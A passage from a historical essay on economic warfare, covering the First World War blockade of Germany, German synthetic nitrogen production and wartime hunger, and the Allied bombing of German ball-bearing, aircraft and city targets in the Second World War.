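| Norway | 53.6 | 25.2 | −53% |
| Switzerland | 8.0 | 21.2 | +165% |

Broadberry and Vonyó write "Norway" twice, once where they mean Sweden, and give the Swiss rise as 265%. The percentages here are calculated from their dollar figures. Switzerland did well because the French considered its economy important to the Allies.

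American entry into the war mattered more than any British measure because it stopped the trade at its source. Britain had been trying to work out, cargo by cargo, which American goods would end up in Germany. The American government could keep goods in port without having to prove where they were going. The neutrals also lost their most powerful defender, whose protests had restrained Britain since 1914. And because the neutrals now depended heavily on American grain and fodder, the Allies could demand limits on their own farm exports. Dutch food exports to Germany fell to nothing in 1918.

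Germany's total imports followed roughly the same timing. Measured in 1913 prices, they rose from 5.9 billion marks in 1915 to 6.4 billion in 1916, then fell to 4.2 billion in 1917. America was only one cause of the fall. Germany's submarine campaign also reduced neutral shipping from February 1917, and the falling mark made it harder for Germany to outbid other buyers. Strøm finds that the Allies never fully controlled Scandinavian trade, even in 1918.

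### Could a harsher blockade have won the war in 1914?

Some people argued that Britain had wasted its best weapon by tightening the blockade so slowly. Montagu Consett, the wartime naval attaché in Scandinavia, made this argument in a book. According to a 1923 review, *Admiral's Disclosure* (Papers Past), he believed that firmer pressure could have shortened the war by months or even years.

The naval historian Nicholas Lambert argued in *Planning Armageddon* (2012) that Britain approved a plan in 1912 to make Germany's economy collapse rapidly by using British control of merchant shipping, telegraph cables and international finance. In his account, the government abandoned the plan soon after the war began and so lost the chance of a quick victory.

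Broadberry and Vonyó reply that the plan would have badly damaged Britain's own economy and alienated the neutrals, above all the United States. They add that Britain did apply harsher measures later, but these were not decisive because Germany adapted. Their first objection is stronger, since American protests against a much milder policy led Britain to soften it in October 1914. The second is only a partial answer to Lambert, because he was arguing for a sudden shock, and gradual pressure gives a target time to adjust.

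Lambert also reasonably argues that the pre-war plans would have been easier to administer. They relied on controlling ships, which numbered in the thousands and which the Admiralty could track, while the policy that replaced them required officials to follow millions of separate cargoes. A blockade based on ships would probably have let fewer goods through in its first year, and stricter licensing of Britain's own exports would certainly have helped.

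The claim that a quick victory was possible goes much further. Germany grew most of its own food, so even a complete halt to imports would not have starved it in a few months. 1914-1918-online also calls the evidence for a fast-acting plan sparse, and criticises Lambert for leaving out the years after early 1916 and the blockade's effects inside Germany.

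## What did Germany make for itself under blockade, and what did the blockade cost it?

Neutral merchants kept Germany supplied with some food, but they could not replace Chilean saltpetre, probably the import that the German war effort could least do without. Saltpetre, or sodium nitrate, is a mineral that supplies fixed nitrogen, which is nitrogen combined with another element, as in nitrates and ammonia. Most of the air is also nitrogen, but its atoms are bonded in pairs that crops and explosives factories cannot use. Farmers needed fixed nitrogen as fertiliser, and munitions makers needed it as nitric acid to turn toluene, a liquid from coal tar, into TNT.

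The chemist Wilhelm Ostwald warned in 1903 that a power able to close Chile's few harbours would leave its enemy almost unable to fight. Germany consumed 222,500 tons of nitrogen in 1913, according to German press figures reproduced in *Nitrogen, Novel High-Pressure Chemistry, and the German War Effort (1900-1918)* (Travis, 2015). Chile supplied 116,000 tons, or 52%. Another 92,000 tons came from ammonia, a by-product of heating coal to make gas and coke. The newest source, a factory process for making ammonia from air, supplied 4,000 tons, less than 2%.

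The German army's plan to defeat France quickly failed in September 1914. The military now calculated that it needed at least 12,000 tons of explosives a month, about twenty times peacetime production. It had captured more than 20,000 tons of saltpetre at Antwerp, and the chemist Fritz Haber believed late that year that other stocks came to around 14,000 tons. Explosives makers needed 20,000 tons of saltpetre in November, and at that rate both stocks would have lasted about seven weeks. On 8 December the Royal Navy destroyed a German squadron off the Falkland Islands, and Germany received no more saltpetre directly from Chile.

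### Nitrogen from the air

Haber and his assistant Robert Le Rossignol had already found a way to make ammonia directly from nitrogen and hydrogen:

$$\mathrm{N_2+3H_2\rightleftharpoons 2NH_3}$$

The reaction is reversible, and forming ammonia gives off heat. At low temperatures the gases react too slowly to be useful. Heating them speeds up the reaction, but it also breaks ammonia back down into its elements. High pressure favours ammonia, because four volumes of gas become two. Haber calculated that at 600°C and 200 times atmospheric pressure the mixture would contain about 8% ammonia. His apparatus removed the ammonia as a liquid and sent the remaining gas round again, so the low yield of each pass mattered little.

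The dye company BASF saw the apparatus work in July 1909 and spent the next four years scaling it up to a factory. Haber's best catalyst, the material that speeds up the reaction, was osmium, and the 100 grams that BASF bought was probably most of the world's supply. Alwin Mittasch, a BASF chemist, ran more than two thousand tests before settling on iron with small amounts of other substances. Hydrogen also seeped into the steel reactors and made them so brittle that they burst. In 1911 BASF's Carl Bosch solved this with a soft iron lining that let hydrogen through slowly and an outer steel wall with small holes that let it escape. The first Haber-Bosch works, at Oppau on the Rhine, opened on 9 September 1913 and made 20 tons of ammonia a day.

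Farmers could use ammonia once a factory had turned it into ammonium sulphate, but explosives makers needed nitric acid. To make it, factories passed ammonia and air over a hot catalyst:

$$\mathrm{4NH_3+5O_2\rightarrow 4NO+6H_2O}$$

$$\mathrm{2NO+O_2\rightarrow 2NO_2}$$

The factory dissolved the nitrogen dioxide from the second reaction in water to make dilute nitric acid, then concentrated the acid. A plant at Gerthe in the Ruhr had used this method since 1908, but it made only 1,495 tons of acid in 1911, and its catalyst was platinum, which Germany had bought from Russia. In 1914 BASF found that iron and bismuth would also work. That October, Bosch promised to supply the army with acid. The government agreed to a subsidy of six million marks in January 1915, and production began in May.

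Oppau was making 80 tons of ammonia a day by January 1916 and 250 tons by early 1917. French aircraft had first bombed it in May 1915, so BASF built its second plant far to the east, at Leuna. Work began there in May 1916, and the first tank wagons of ammonia left eleven months later. By the end of the war Leuna was producing 400 tons a day.

Two other routes mattered at least as much in the early years. Coke ovens still supplied ammonia as a by-product. Other works made calcium cyanamide by heating coal and lime in an electric furnace to form calcium carbide, which absorbs nitrogen at high temperatures. Farmers could spread the cyanamide on their fields, or a factory could treat it with steam to release ammonia. The process needed enormous amounts of electricity, but by 1914 manufacturers knew how to run it on a large scale. In March 1915 the government commissioned new cyanamide works,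 and the chemical company Hoechst turned much of their output into nitric acid. Even in 1918, Hoechst made 375 tons of nitric acid a day to BASF's 140, although some of the ammonia Hoechst used came from Oppau.

### How much depended on one new process?

The German statistical yearbook's *Internationale Übersichten* (international tables) give output by year. The final column of the table below is a rough estimate, based on the assumptions that both products were about 20% nitrogen and that the yearbook's unofficial sulphate totals include ammonia that went into acid.

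| Thousand tons | Ammonium sulphate | From coke ovens | Calcium cyanamide | Nitrogen in both products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1913 | 549 | 448 | 49 | 120 |
| 1914 | 414 | 380 | 66 | 96 |
| 1915 | 500 | 314 | 74 | 115 |
| 1916 | 600 | 313 | 171 | 154 |
| 1917 | 700 | 262 | 183 | 177 |
| 1918 | 850 | 248 | 178 | 206 |

In 1915 Germany was making only about half as much nitrogen as it had consumed in 1913, while its army needed far more. Output did not approach 1913 consumption until the last year of the war. Travis says Germany was producing close to 600,000 tons of cyanamide a year at the end of the war. That is hard to reconcile with the yearbook, where German output never exceeds 250,000 tons even in the early 1920s.

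Coke-oven output fell by 45%, so Germany could not have met its needs from coal. Sulphate from other sources, mostly Haber-Bosch by the later years, rose from about a third of the two products' combined tonnage in 1915 to nearly 60% in 1918. *Concentrated Nitric Acid and Expansion of the Nitrogen Industry*, another 2015 work by Travis, quotes two British judgements on how long Germany could have fought without Haber-Bosch. Harold Hartley, who reported on a British inspection of German chemical factories in 1919, thought that Germany probably could not have fought on after 1916. Victor Lefebure, a wartime gas officer, put the limit at the summer of 1915. Hartley's date is more plausible, because BASF began making acid only in May 1915 and munitions makers relied heavily on cyanamide for some time afterwards.

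Germany was lucky with its timing. In 1910 BASF did not have a reactor that could survive the Haber-Bosch process. By 1914 it had a working factory, and building more mostly took money, labour and steel. The process supplied less than 2% of the nitrogen Germany consumed in 1913, so an attacker who looked only at that share could easily have dismissed it.

### Metals, rubber and oil

Germans called substitute goods *ersatz*, and some worked well. According to Broadberry and Vonyó, state money for exploration and new mines raised output of nickel, tin and tungsten. The government also collected everyday objects and melted them down for copper, brass and bronze. The historian Alan Kramer reports in 1914-1918-Online's article on the blockade that production of metals other than iron trebled during the war. In 1918 Germany still had enough of these metals to make munitions for at least another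 year. Pre-war planners had expected the Ruhr's stocks of them and of rubber to last three months.

Germany also drew on the land it occupied. Belgium supplied coal, northern France had rich iron ore, and the occupiers took machinery and scrap metal. Poland yielded few materials, but about 600,000 Poles were working on German farms by the summer of 1917, some of them by force.

Germany failed most clearly to replace its oil imports, which had met 90% of its needs and came mostly from the United States. Benzene from coke ovens could replace some petrol, but not nearly enough, and Germany did not yet have the large synthetic fuel industry it would have in the next war. When the Central Powers occupied Romania, they found that British engineers had sabotaged the oil wells. By 1918 the army was short of petrol, lubricants and rubber. In October of that year Crown Prince Rupprecht, who commanded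 an army group, wrote that the air force would be grounded within two months if Romanian petrol stopped coming.

Food substitutes did little better. The potato harvest of 1916 was less than half the size of the 1913 harvest. In the months that followed, which Germans remember as the turnip winter, people in the cities ate swedes, a kind of turnip that had little food value and that most of them disliked.

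### What the war took from the farms

The army needed nitrogen for explosives, and farms needed it for fertiliser. German farms received 210,000 tons of nitrogen in fertiliser in 1913–14, 98,000 the next year and 73,000 in 1915–16. Supplies recovered only to 92,000 tons in 1917–18. Kramer writes that by the end of 1915 industry was meeting 70% of agriculture's demand for nitrogen, but farms received only about 35% of their pre-war amount in 1915–16, so he must be measuring demand by something other than pre-war use.

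Two-thirds of the men who worked in agriculture joined the army, which also requisitioned horses. The area under wheat fell by 32%, under potatoes by 31% and under rye by 23%. Factories had turned to war production, so farmers could buy little with the money they earned. The government capped prices one product at a time, and by 1916 there was a War Corporation for Sauerkraut. Farmers responded to the caps by switching to uncapped products, eating more of their own crops or selling on the black market.

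The worst official mistake was the slaughter of pigs early in the war. In December 1914 the Eltzbacher commission, a group of academics and officials, reported that Germany could feed itself through a long war if people changed their diet. It reasoned that pigs were eating grain and potatoes that people could eat, and on its advice Germany killed nine million pigs by mid-April 1915. A similar substitution helped Britain, where farmers turned pasture over to grain. But in Germany the slaughter damaged later harvests, because pigs also produced manure, which became more valuable as artificial fertiliser ran short.

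Broadberry and Vonyó give figures for farm output and for deaths among women. Counting only women removes most of the effect of deaths in battle.

| Year | German farm output (1913 = 100) | Deaths per 1,000 women, Germany | Deaths per 1,000 women, England and Wales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1913 | 100 | 14.3 | 12.2 |
| 1914 | 89 | 15.2 | 12.4 |
| 1915 | 85 | 15.3 | 13.2 |
| 1916 | 65 | 15.2 | 11.7 |
| 1917 | 60 | 17.6 | 11.4 |
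| 1918 | 60 | 21.6 | 14.6 |

In 1917 the death rate among German women was 23% above its 1913 level, while the English rate had fallen. The German rate reached 51% above its 1913 level in 1918, but the 1917 figure is a better guide to the effect of hunger because the influenza pandemic of 1918 raised the rate sharply in both countries.

Official rations provided 1,344 calories a day per person in autumn 1916 and as little as 1,100 by summer 1917, about a third of what the British authorities thought a working man needed. People could not live on that, so those who could afford it bought food on the black market. In the year to July 1918, the meat ration was 20% of peacetime consumption, butter 21% and flour 47%, while potatoes had recovered to 94%. Soldiers at the front, farmers and the rich ate tolerably well. About two-thirds of civilians went short of food from 1915 onwards, and Kramer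 gives estimates of 478,500 to 800,000 civilian deaths from hunger-related diseases.

### How much of the hunger came from the blockade?

Many Germans, and many historians since, have blamed the blockade for nearly all of it. Broadberry and Vonyó test this with a short calculation. Before the war, home production supplied 80% of the food that Germans ate and imports supplied 20%. Farm output fell by 40% between 1913 and 1918, and by 1917 the volume of imports had fallen by 61%. Multiplying each share by its fall gives:

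$$0.80\times 40\%=32.0\%\qquad 0.20\times 61\%=12.2\%$$

Food consumption therefore fell by about 44.2%. Lost imports account for 12.2 percentage points, or 27.6% of the fall, and lost home production for the other 72.4%. The paper's conclusion puts the blockade's share of the fall at 17.5% to 27.6%.

The 61% refers to imports of all kinds, and food imports may have fallen by more. But even if food imports had stopped completely, they would get only 38% of the blame by the same method. Grain followed the same pattern between 1916 and 1917, when monthly imports of rye and wheat fell by about 17,000 tons and the monthly harvest fell by 282,000.

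The calculation wrongly treats the fall in farm output as unrelated to the blockade. Before the war Germany imported about 6 million tons of animal fodder a year, as well as the saltpetre. Without these imports, German farms produced less meat, milk and grain, and the calculation counts the whole reduction as a failure of home production.

Suppose a fraction f of the fall in farm output came from lost imports of fertiliser and fodder. The share of the hunger due to lost imports is then:

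$$\text{share}=\frac{12.2+32f}{44.2}$$

The share rises from 27.6% to 35% if f is a tenth, and to 46% if f is a quarter. It passes 50% when f reaches 31%. The value of f is uncertain, but the fertiliser figures suggest it was not small. Between 1913–14 and 1917–18, farms lost 118,000 tons of nitrogen a year, almost exactly what Chile used to supply.

Yet mobilisation caused that loss as much as the blockade did. In 1917 and 1918 German works made roughly 190,000 tons of nitrogen a year, nearly enough for farms to use as much as before the war. Farms received about half of it, and most of the rest must have gone into explosives. Germany could have made its explosives from Chilean nitrate, as the Allies did, if the seas had been open. Its new factories could also have covered most of what farmers needed if there had been no war to supply. Farms lost so much because the blockade and mobilisation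 happened together, so the loss can't be divided cleanly between them.

An average over all calories also hides how heavily Germany depended on imports for some foods. Before the war it imported about 40% of its fats and oils, including 97% of those from plants. In 1917 it imported only 5,181 tons of fats, less than 1% of the prewar amount. If home production of fats fell by 40%, like farm output as a whole, lost imports would account for about 63% of the shortage. Matthias Blum's study of military conscription records, which Broadberry and Vonyó cite, also fits a larger role for imports. It found that people born during the war in the food-importing regions along the northern coast and the Rhine were among those worst affected by malnutrition.

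Kramer accepts that imports collapsed but objects to attributing this to the blockade. Germany had bought much of its fodder from Russia and nearly half of its oilseeds from the British Empire, and both would have stopped selling to an enemy even without a naval blockade. This objection matters much more for judging the navy than for judging resource denial as a whole, because refusing to sell also deprives an opponent. He also thinks that causes inside Germany probably reduced food supplies more than causes outside it did.

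The timing supports him, since the blockade was almost complete by 1918, yet Germans had more to eat than in the turnip winter. Russia's cities were also short of food by 1916, though the country had exported food before the war. Its railways broke down, and it too had taken men and horses from its farms.

Gerd Hardach, whose history of the war economy supplied some of the figures in the calculation, had already reached a similar view, that the blockade did less to cause the economic decline of Germany and its allies than the war's excessive demands did. Avner Offer argued that Germans ate less and sometimes went hungry but did not starve. He also blamed officials who preferred compulsion to price incentives. Mary Cox used wartime and post-war surveys of height and weight to show that the deprivation was real. Broadberry and Vonyó list her among those who attribute Germany's collapse to the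 blockade, but body measurements alone cannot establish why people ate badly.

Hardach was probably right that mobilisation did more harm than the blockade. But 27.6% looks too low for the effect of lost imports, and a third to a half seems more likely once fertiliser and fodder are included.

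## Why did bombing German factories not stop war production?

By the Second World War, aircraft could attack the factories inside Germany that a naval blockade could not reach. British and American strategic air forces dropped about two million tons of bombs on Germany and the rest of Axis Europe, according to Harrison. Yet German arms output in the summer of 1944 was more than three times what it had been in early 1942.

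Allied airmen disagreed about what to attack. Some wanted to destroy a few industries on which all the others depended. Others thought Germany would make up for any such loss with stocks, substitutes and new sites, so they preferred to wreck whole cities. The British official history, *The Strategic Air Offensive Against Germany 1939-1945* (Webster and Frankland, 1961), records that Sir Arthur Harris, who commanded Britain's bombers, dismissed the first group as "panacea mongers".

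### Why planners chose ball bearings

A ball bearing supports a shaft on a ring of steel balls so that the shaft turns with little friction. Aircraft, tanks and trucks needed ball bearings. The German aircraft industry alone used 2.4 million a month, according to the military writer John T. Correll.

Germany and Austria had 42 plants that made ball and roller bearings. Three of them, in the small Bavarian town of Schweinfurt, made 45% of the bearings by number and 52% by value. Plants in Stuttgart, Berlin and Steyr made most of the rest. Experts at Britain's Ministry of Economic Warfare studied this industry more closely than any other except oil, and their estimates of each factory's output were very accurate. The CIA's *Beginnings of Air Targeting* describes American analysts cleaning a pile of German bearings to record the markings on them.

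But German plants met only about three-quarters of Germany's need for bearings. The rest came from Sweden, France and Italy, so Schweinfurt supplied about 39% of the bearings Germany used, by value. When the Air Staff asked Arthur Harris to attack the town in November 1942, he objected that Germany might have larger stocks than the ministry supposed and might force Sweden to send more. Webster and Frankland remark that Harris was hardly qualified to overrule the experts but was much nearer the truth than they were.

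### The raids of August and October 1943

The Americans made the first attack on Schweinfurt on 17 August 1943, sending 200 bombers in daylight and losing 36. According to the United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report (European War)* (1945), the town's output of bearings in September was 35% of its earlier level. If Germany's other sources held steady, it had lost about a quarter of its normal supply.

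The Americans sent 228 bombers back to Schweinfurt on 14 October. No Allied fighter could yet escort them all the way, and German fighters and anti-aircraft guns destroyed 62 and damaged another 138. At that rate of loss, a bomber had about a one in five chance of surviving five such missions. The Americans stopped flying deep into Germany without escorts, and nobody attacked Schweinfurt again for four months.

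The October raid did more damage than any other on Schweinfurt. It wrecked a department that made steel balls for a second factory in the town and for a plant in Stuttgart, so the bombers had hit a critical supplier within an industry that was itself critical to arms production. Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, told Hitler that further attacks would bring arms production to a standstill.

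### How Germany got round the shortage

Speer gave Philip Kessler overriding authority to requisition men and materials. Kessler's organisation ordered every firm to report the bearings it held and threatened severe penalties for false reports. By 9 November firms had reported eight million bearings, and officials moved four and a half million of these to firms that were short. Webster and Frankland put the stocks at six to twelve months' supply of nearly every type. British experts had considered whether such large stocks might exist and decided they did not, because firms did not usually hold so much. The Germans had not known about them either.

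Engineers also reduced the need for ball bearings by redesigning equipment to use other types, including the plain bearings in Olson's example, in which the shaft turns in a simple sleeve. Kessler's staff controlled new orders and assigned each type of bearing to the plants best able to make it.

More bearings came from Sweden. The Swedish company SKF had founded the largest bearing business in Schweinfurt and had invested heavily in Germany. Sweden had agreed with Britain to limit the value of its bearing exports to Germany, but the agreement did not specify types, so SKF sent the types Germany needed most. *Swedish Ball-Bearings*, a press report of May 1944, describes an American envoy with authority to spend $30 million buying up the company's output. A new agreement in June reduced the quantities and closed the loophole, and exports stopped altogether in October, more than a year after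 the first raid.

German firms made repairs faster than British planners had expected, building new machines in four months rather than nine. Bombs destroyed buildings much more easily than the machines inside. Bombing was also inaccurate. Over the whole war, only about 20% of the bombs that American crews aimed at precision targets fell within 1,000 feet of the aiming point.

By the time the British bombed Schweinfurt in February 1944, its ball-bearing plants had moved 34% of their resources elsewhere. Attacks on Berlin, Stuttgart and Steyr helped halve total German bearing output by April. But blast walls protected the remaining machines, and bombs seriously damaged only 10% of them. Smaller plants made up much of the lost output, and total production returned to its earlier level by autumn.

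The United States Strategic Bombing Survey examined the industry's records, questioned its managers and customers, and found no evidence of a measurable effect on essential war production. Shortages could still have occurred, and a German witness in EUCMH's *The Effects of Allied Bombing of Germany* (2022) said that a lack of bearings, as well as fuel, had held up the development of jet aircraft.

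In July 1944 the Ministry of Economic Warfare believed that bombing had cut German bearing output by more than half, but admitted that it could find no effect on arms production. Arthur Harris replied that such a cut would have been fatal if bearings were as vital as the ministry claimed. He overlooked the stocks of bearings that factories held. A factory can lose half its deliveries of a vital part and keep working normally until its stock runs out.

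### Would more raids have been fatal?

Speer told Allied interrogators in July 1945 that sustained attacks on ball bearings could have halted the arms industry in four months. EUCMH's *Heavy Strategic Bombing Against Germany* (2022) reproduces a statement, apparently also by Speer, listing bearings and power stations among the targets whose loss could have left Germany defenceless.

A simple calculation gives some idea of how long stocks could have lasted. If firms held S months' supply, went on using bearings at the normal rate, and lost a fraction L of their deliveries, their stocks would have lasted:

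$$T=\frac{S}{L}\ \text{months}$$

If bombing had stopped every bearing plant in Germany and Austria while imports continued, L would have been 0.75. Six months' stock would then have lasted eight months, twice as long as German firms needed to build new machines. Using fewer bearings would have stretched the stock further.

An average can hide a shortage of one type, and Kessler did have trouble with some. The size of the stock is also uncertain. Eight million bearings would have supplied the aircraft industry alone for little more than three months at Correll's rate of use, which is hard to reconcile with six to twelve months' supply for everyone. Speer's four months would be quite plausible if the census had found every bearing in Germany, but small stocks could hardly have allowed German arms output to keep rising in the spring of 1944, when bearing output was down by half.

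Webster and Frankland reject Speer's claim. They point out that he made his alarming report to Hitler before he knew about the stocks, and that the head of the German aircraft inspection service disagreed with him. Faster attacks would have caught more machines before the Germans moved them, and could have delayed some weapons. To do more than that, the Allies would have had to close the plants at Stuttgart, Berlin and Steyr as well, and stop the Swedish deliveries. They could not have done this in autumn 1943, when they lost more than a quarter of the attacking force in a single raid on Schweinfurt.

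### The aircraft factories

The Allies wanted to destroy bearings mainly because fighter aircraft needed them, and they attacked the aircraft plants too. In 1943 American bombers dropped about 5,100 tons on 14 plants, most of which made airframes (the bodies and wings of aircraft). Between July and December, the number of new Me-109 and FW-190 fighters that the German air force accepted each month fell from 1,050 to 560. Part of the fall came from bad weather, which delayed some test flights, and from firms losing output because they were already moving their plants.

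The heaviest attack began in the last week of February 1944. Long-range American fighters could now escort the bombers, which dropped another 3,636 tons on aircraft plants that week. Over the following weeks, the bombers hit every known aircraft plant. Webster and Frankland estimate that bombs destroyed or badly damaged nearly 90% of the plants that made fighter airframes.

In March 1944 the German air force nevertheless accepted more aircraft than it had in January. Monthly acceptances of fighters peaked at 3,375 in September. Over the whole year the air force reportedly accepted 39,807 aircraft of all types, compared with 15,596 in 1942.

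The airframe industry had a lot of spare capacity because the air force had ordered so few aircraft. In 1941 the air force's chief of staff said he would not know what to do with more than 360 new fighters a month. Erhard Milch, who ran aircraft production, had also built up stocks of materials, parts and tools for a later expansion. After the February raids, Speer's ministry took over responsibility for production and set up a fighter staff, the *Jägerstab*, under his deputy Karl-Otto Saur. It cut the number of aircraft types, replaced poor managers and put undamaged machines back into use. It also split production into many small units, which the Allies found hard to locate and could not destroy all at once.

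Saur later argued that the bombing had increased production by forcing this reorganisation. Webster and Frankland doubt it, since Speer was likely to take over the industry anyway. Many Germans thought the Allies should have bombed the engine factories, which had less spare capacity. That might have worked better, but by September 1944 bombing had destroyed only 5% of the machine tools in the engine industry.

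The economist John Kenneth Galbraith, who directed the American survey's work on the overall effects of bombing, called the attacks on bearing and aircraft plants "sadly useless" in an article carried by Outlook India. That is a fair judgement of their effect on production, but the February raids also forced German fighters into combat. American escorts claimed to have destroyed more than 1,100 of them in each of the first three months of 1944. Germany could replace the aircraft, but it could not train pilots fast enough. According to German generals, their air force had only 80 working aircraft to oppose the invasion on the day of the Normandy landings in June.

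Even the American investigators could not establish what happened to all the fighters recorded as built in German factories that summer. Allied aircraft destroyed many on the ground, and others crashed or were attacked on their way to the front. Some may have existed only in inflated production figures. The raids weakened the German air force mainly by drawing it into battle, and damage to the factories contributed little.

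### What dispersal cost

Dispersal protected factories but made them less efficient. A large aircraft plant could bring parts together under one roof and keep specialised workers busy. Once managers split it up, they needed more transport and more supervisors, and they lost the advantages of having experienced suppliers nearby. Each site also had to stock more parts in case deliveries were late. German estimates reported by Harrison suggest that Germany lost up to half of its potential supply of Messerschmitt fighters because of dispersal between the summer of 1943 and early 1944.

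The new sites also needed buildings. Harrison and Voth (2025), in *War of attrition*, report that Germany moved 4,100 factories in the year to November 1944, using more than 70% of the available construction materials. They compare the effort with the Soviet evacuation of industry from the path of the German army in 1941 and 1942. Bombing destroyed about a sixth of the industrial buildings and equipment in what became the British and American zones of western Germany. But Germany had built so much during the war that West German industry in 1945 still had 20% more fixed capital than in 1936, before allowing for wear.

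Quality may also have suffered. Inspectors found it harder to check work at scattered sites, and the *Jägerstab* may have produced extra aircraft at the expense of spare parts. Webster and Frankland think that standard fighters flew about as well as before, but that bombing delayed the new jets. Dispersed plants also depended more on the railways, which mattered a great deal once the Allies attacked the rail network.

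Much of the labour for all this came from abroad. More than seven million foreigners worked in Germany during the war, many of them prisoners of war or civilians taken by force, and the occupied east supplied the most. By 1944 foreigners made up one in five civilian workers in industry, transport and agriculture. Coercing people from conquered countries helped Germany recover from bombing, because the authorities could send large numbers of people to clear rubble and repair factories without taking as many from essential production. Speer put the number of people working on air raid precautions and bomb repair in 1944 at between one and one and a half million.

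### Bombing whole towns

Arthur Harris preferred to destroy towns at night. This suited his equipment, since early in the war British crews could not find anything smaller in the dark. Bombing a town could kill workers, destroy their homes and cut off gas and water, even if the factories survived. The strategic air forces dropped about 31% of their bomb tonnage in these area raids.

German factories often stood on the edge of a town, where they escaped the worst damage. The raids on Hamburg in July and August 1943 destroyed about a third of the city's houses, killed tens of thousands of people, and alarmed German leaders more than any later raid on a city. But in ten bombed cities that American investigators studied, production largely recovered within a few weeks of a raid.

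The British Bombing Survey Unit tried to measure the loss by comparing 21 heavily bombed towns with 14 that had largely escaped, using the second group to estimate how output might have grown without bombing. Between April 1943 and June 1944 total output rose in both groups, but in the bombed towns it was 13.7% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others. War output was only 6% lower, and the gap narrowed over time. Managers and officials evidently gave war factories first claim on repairs, labour and materials, and left civilian industry to absorb most of the damage.

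Comparing bombed towns with spared ones could understate or overstate the national loss of output. If a bombed factory failed to deliver parts to a spared town, output would fall in both places and the comparison would miss some of the damage. If the authorities moved orders from bombed towns to spared ones, the comparison would overstate the national loss, because the moved work would count as a loss in the bombed towns and as normal growth in the spared ones.

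The table gives the two teams' estimates of the output that area raids cost Germany as a whole, as Harrison reports them.

| Period | American estimate, total output | British estimate, all industry | British estimate, war industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1942 | 2.5% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| 1943, first half | 9% for the year | 3.5% | 3.3% |
| 1943, second half | | 10.5% | 6.9% |
| 1944, first half | 17% for the year | 5.7% | 2.4% |
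| 1944, second half | | 9.0% | 2.6% |

The Americans calculated that Germany lost 2.71% of a year's output to 39,900 tons of bombs dropped on ten cities. They applied the same rate, about 0.07% for every thousand tons, to all area bombing. This assumes that each ton did equal damage, although many of the later bombs must have fallen on ruins. Their figure of 17% for 1944 is therefore probably too high, and the British figures for that year average less than half as much. The British estimate for war industry in late 1944 is largely conjecture, because it assumes that officials could still protect arms factories as well as they had in the spring.

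Output figures also don't measure all the harm that bombing did to Germany's war effort. An anti-aircraft gun outside Berlin counted as arms production, but it was no use against the Soviet army. Speer estimated that in 1944 air defence took between a fifth and a half of several kinds of equipment, including heavy ammunition and electronics. More than half of the 93,000 military aircraft that Germany built after 1941 were fighters, and many of them spent the war defending German cities.

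Each side lost around 40,000 aircraft, but the Allied ones cost more and carried larger crews. The Allies could sustain these losses because their economies were much bigger.

### Did the Ruhr raids stop the growth of arms output?

From March to July 1943 British bombers attacked a dozen towns in the Ruhr, which had about 69% of Germany's pre-war steel capacity, and broke two large dams. The historian Adam Tooze argues that this campaign did far more harm than the averages suggest. An official index of German arms output, set at 100 for the first months of 1942, rose to a little over 230 by the middle of 1943, then stayed at about that level until early 1944. Tooze, who relies largely on Speer's own worried reports, concludes that the Ruhr raids were the decisive cause of this halt in growth.

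The British survey unit's figures partly support him. The unit estimated the capacity of every specialised arms plant and compared it with actual output. Harrison dated the first shortfall to the third quarter of 1943, but later work by Harrison and Voth put it in the second quarter, which better fits the timing of the Ruhr raids.

But much of the pause came from the aircraft industry, and little of that industry was in the Ruhr. Bombing had damaged Germany's main aluminium processing plant at Ludwigshafen, well south of the Ruhr, and aircraft firms were busy dispersing their factories. Both problems resulted from Allied bombing, as Tooze would expect, but not from the raids on the Ruhr.

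The estimated losses are also too small to explain a pause of more than six months in the growth of arms output. Output had been rising by nearly 8 index points a month. Area raids reduced war industry's output by an estimated 6.9% in the second half of 1943, or about 17 points, which is only a little more than two months' growth. Harrison and Voth's own estimate of the shortfall is almost the same, at 16 points.

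Tooze could reply that the British unit, which measured output against the capacity of existing plants, would have missed factories and machines that Germany never built because the Ruhr could not supply the steel. Nobody has a good estimate of that loss. The evidence supports the view that bombing stopped the growth of arms output for a time, but not that the Ruhr raids were the main cause. By the summer of 1944 the index had passed 300.

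### Did Germany have slack to draw on?

The American investigators thought Germany withstood bombing because it had never fully mobilised. Hitler had planned for short wars, and in September 1941 he was so confident of beating the Soviet Union that he ordered cuts in arms production. Much of German industry worked only one shift a day throughout the war. Fewer German women took industrial jobs than in the First World War, and the average working week was shorter than in Britain. On this view, Speer tripled arms output partly because his predecessors had left so much capacity unused.

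Later historians, including Richard Overy, have disputed this. Harrison agrees with them that Germany had mobilised heavily much earlier than the Allies realised. By 1943, German civilians were consuming 20% less than in 1939, which suggests the economy was not comfortable. Arms output also grew less than the official index showed. The index served to promote Speer's reputation, included goods made in occupied countries without showing where they came from, and did not account for a decline in quality.

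Yet Harrison and Voth also say that Germany kept considerable slack until 1944. Both views can be true, because an economy can be short of workers and still have plenty of machines. If a factory runs one shift a day, its managers can make up for a wrecked lathe by running another one at night. German civilians had much less to spare than industry, which had spare machines, spare airframe capacity and large stocks of parts. Bombing factories mostly destroyed things of this kind.

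That reserve was nearly gone by the end of 1944, when ordinary workers' rations had lost up to 15% of their calories and almost a quarter of their protein. Nazi leaders remembered the unrest of 1918 and were afraid to cut civilian supplies much further. Damage that civilians had previously absorbed began to reduce weapons output. At the same time, the Allies were dropping several times as many bombs as in 1943 and aiming more of them at oil plants and railways.

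## Why did attacks on oil and railways do more damage than attacks on factories?

Over the whole war, Allied strategic air forces aimed 11% of their bombs at oil targets and 27% at railways and waterways. Harrison reports that the British Bombing Survey Unit thought the oil and transport campaigns were the only two that "achieved their essential object". Both began in earnest only in 1944.

### Making petrol from coal

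Germany had plenty of coal but little oil, and its army had run short of fuel in 1918. *Germany's Synthetic Fuel Industry 1927-45* (Stranges) describes two processes the Germans used to turn coal into liquid fuel. Friedrich Bergius developed one of them, hydrogenation, between 1910 and 1925. Petrol contains much more hydrogen than coal, so the process forces hydrogen into the coal, using a catalyst at 200 to 700 times atmospheric pressure and 400 to 600°C (Krammer 1978, *Fueling the Third Reich*). BASF had already learned to make hydrogen cheaply and to work at high pressure when it developed synthetic ammonia. IG Farben, the chemical combine that absorbed BASF, built the first hydrogenation plant at Leuna, where BASF had built its second ammonia works.

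Franz Fischer and Hans Tropsch found another method in 1923. Their process uses steam to break coal down into carbon monoxide and hydrogen, then combines these gases into chains of carbon and hydrogen:

$$\mathrm{C+H_2O\rightarrow CO+H_2}$$

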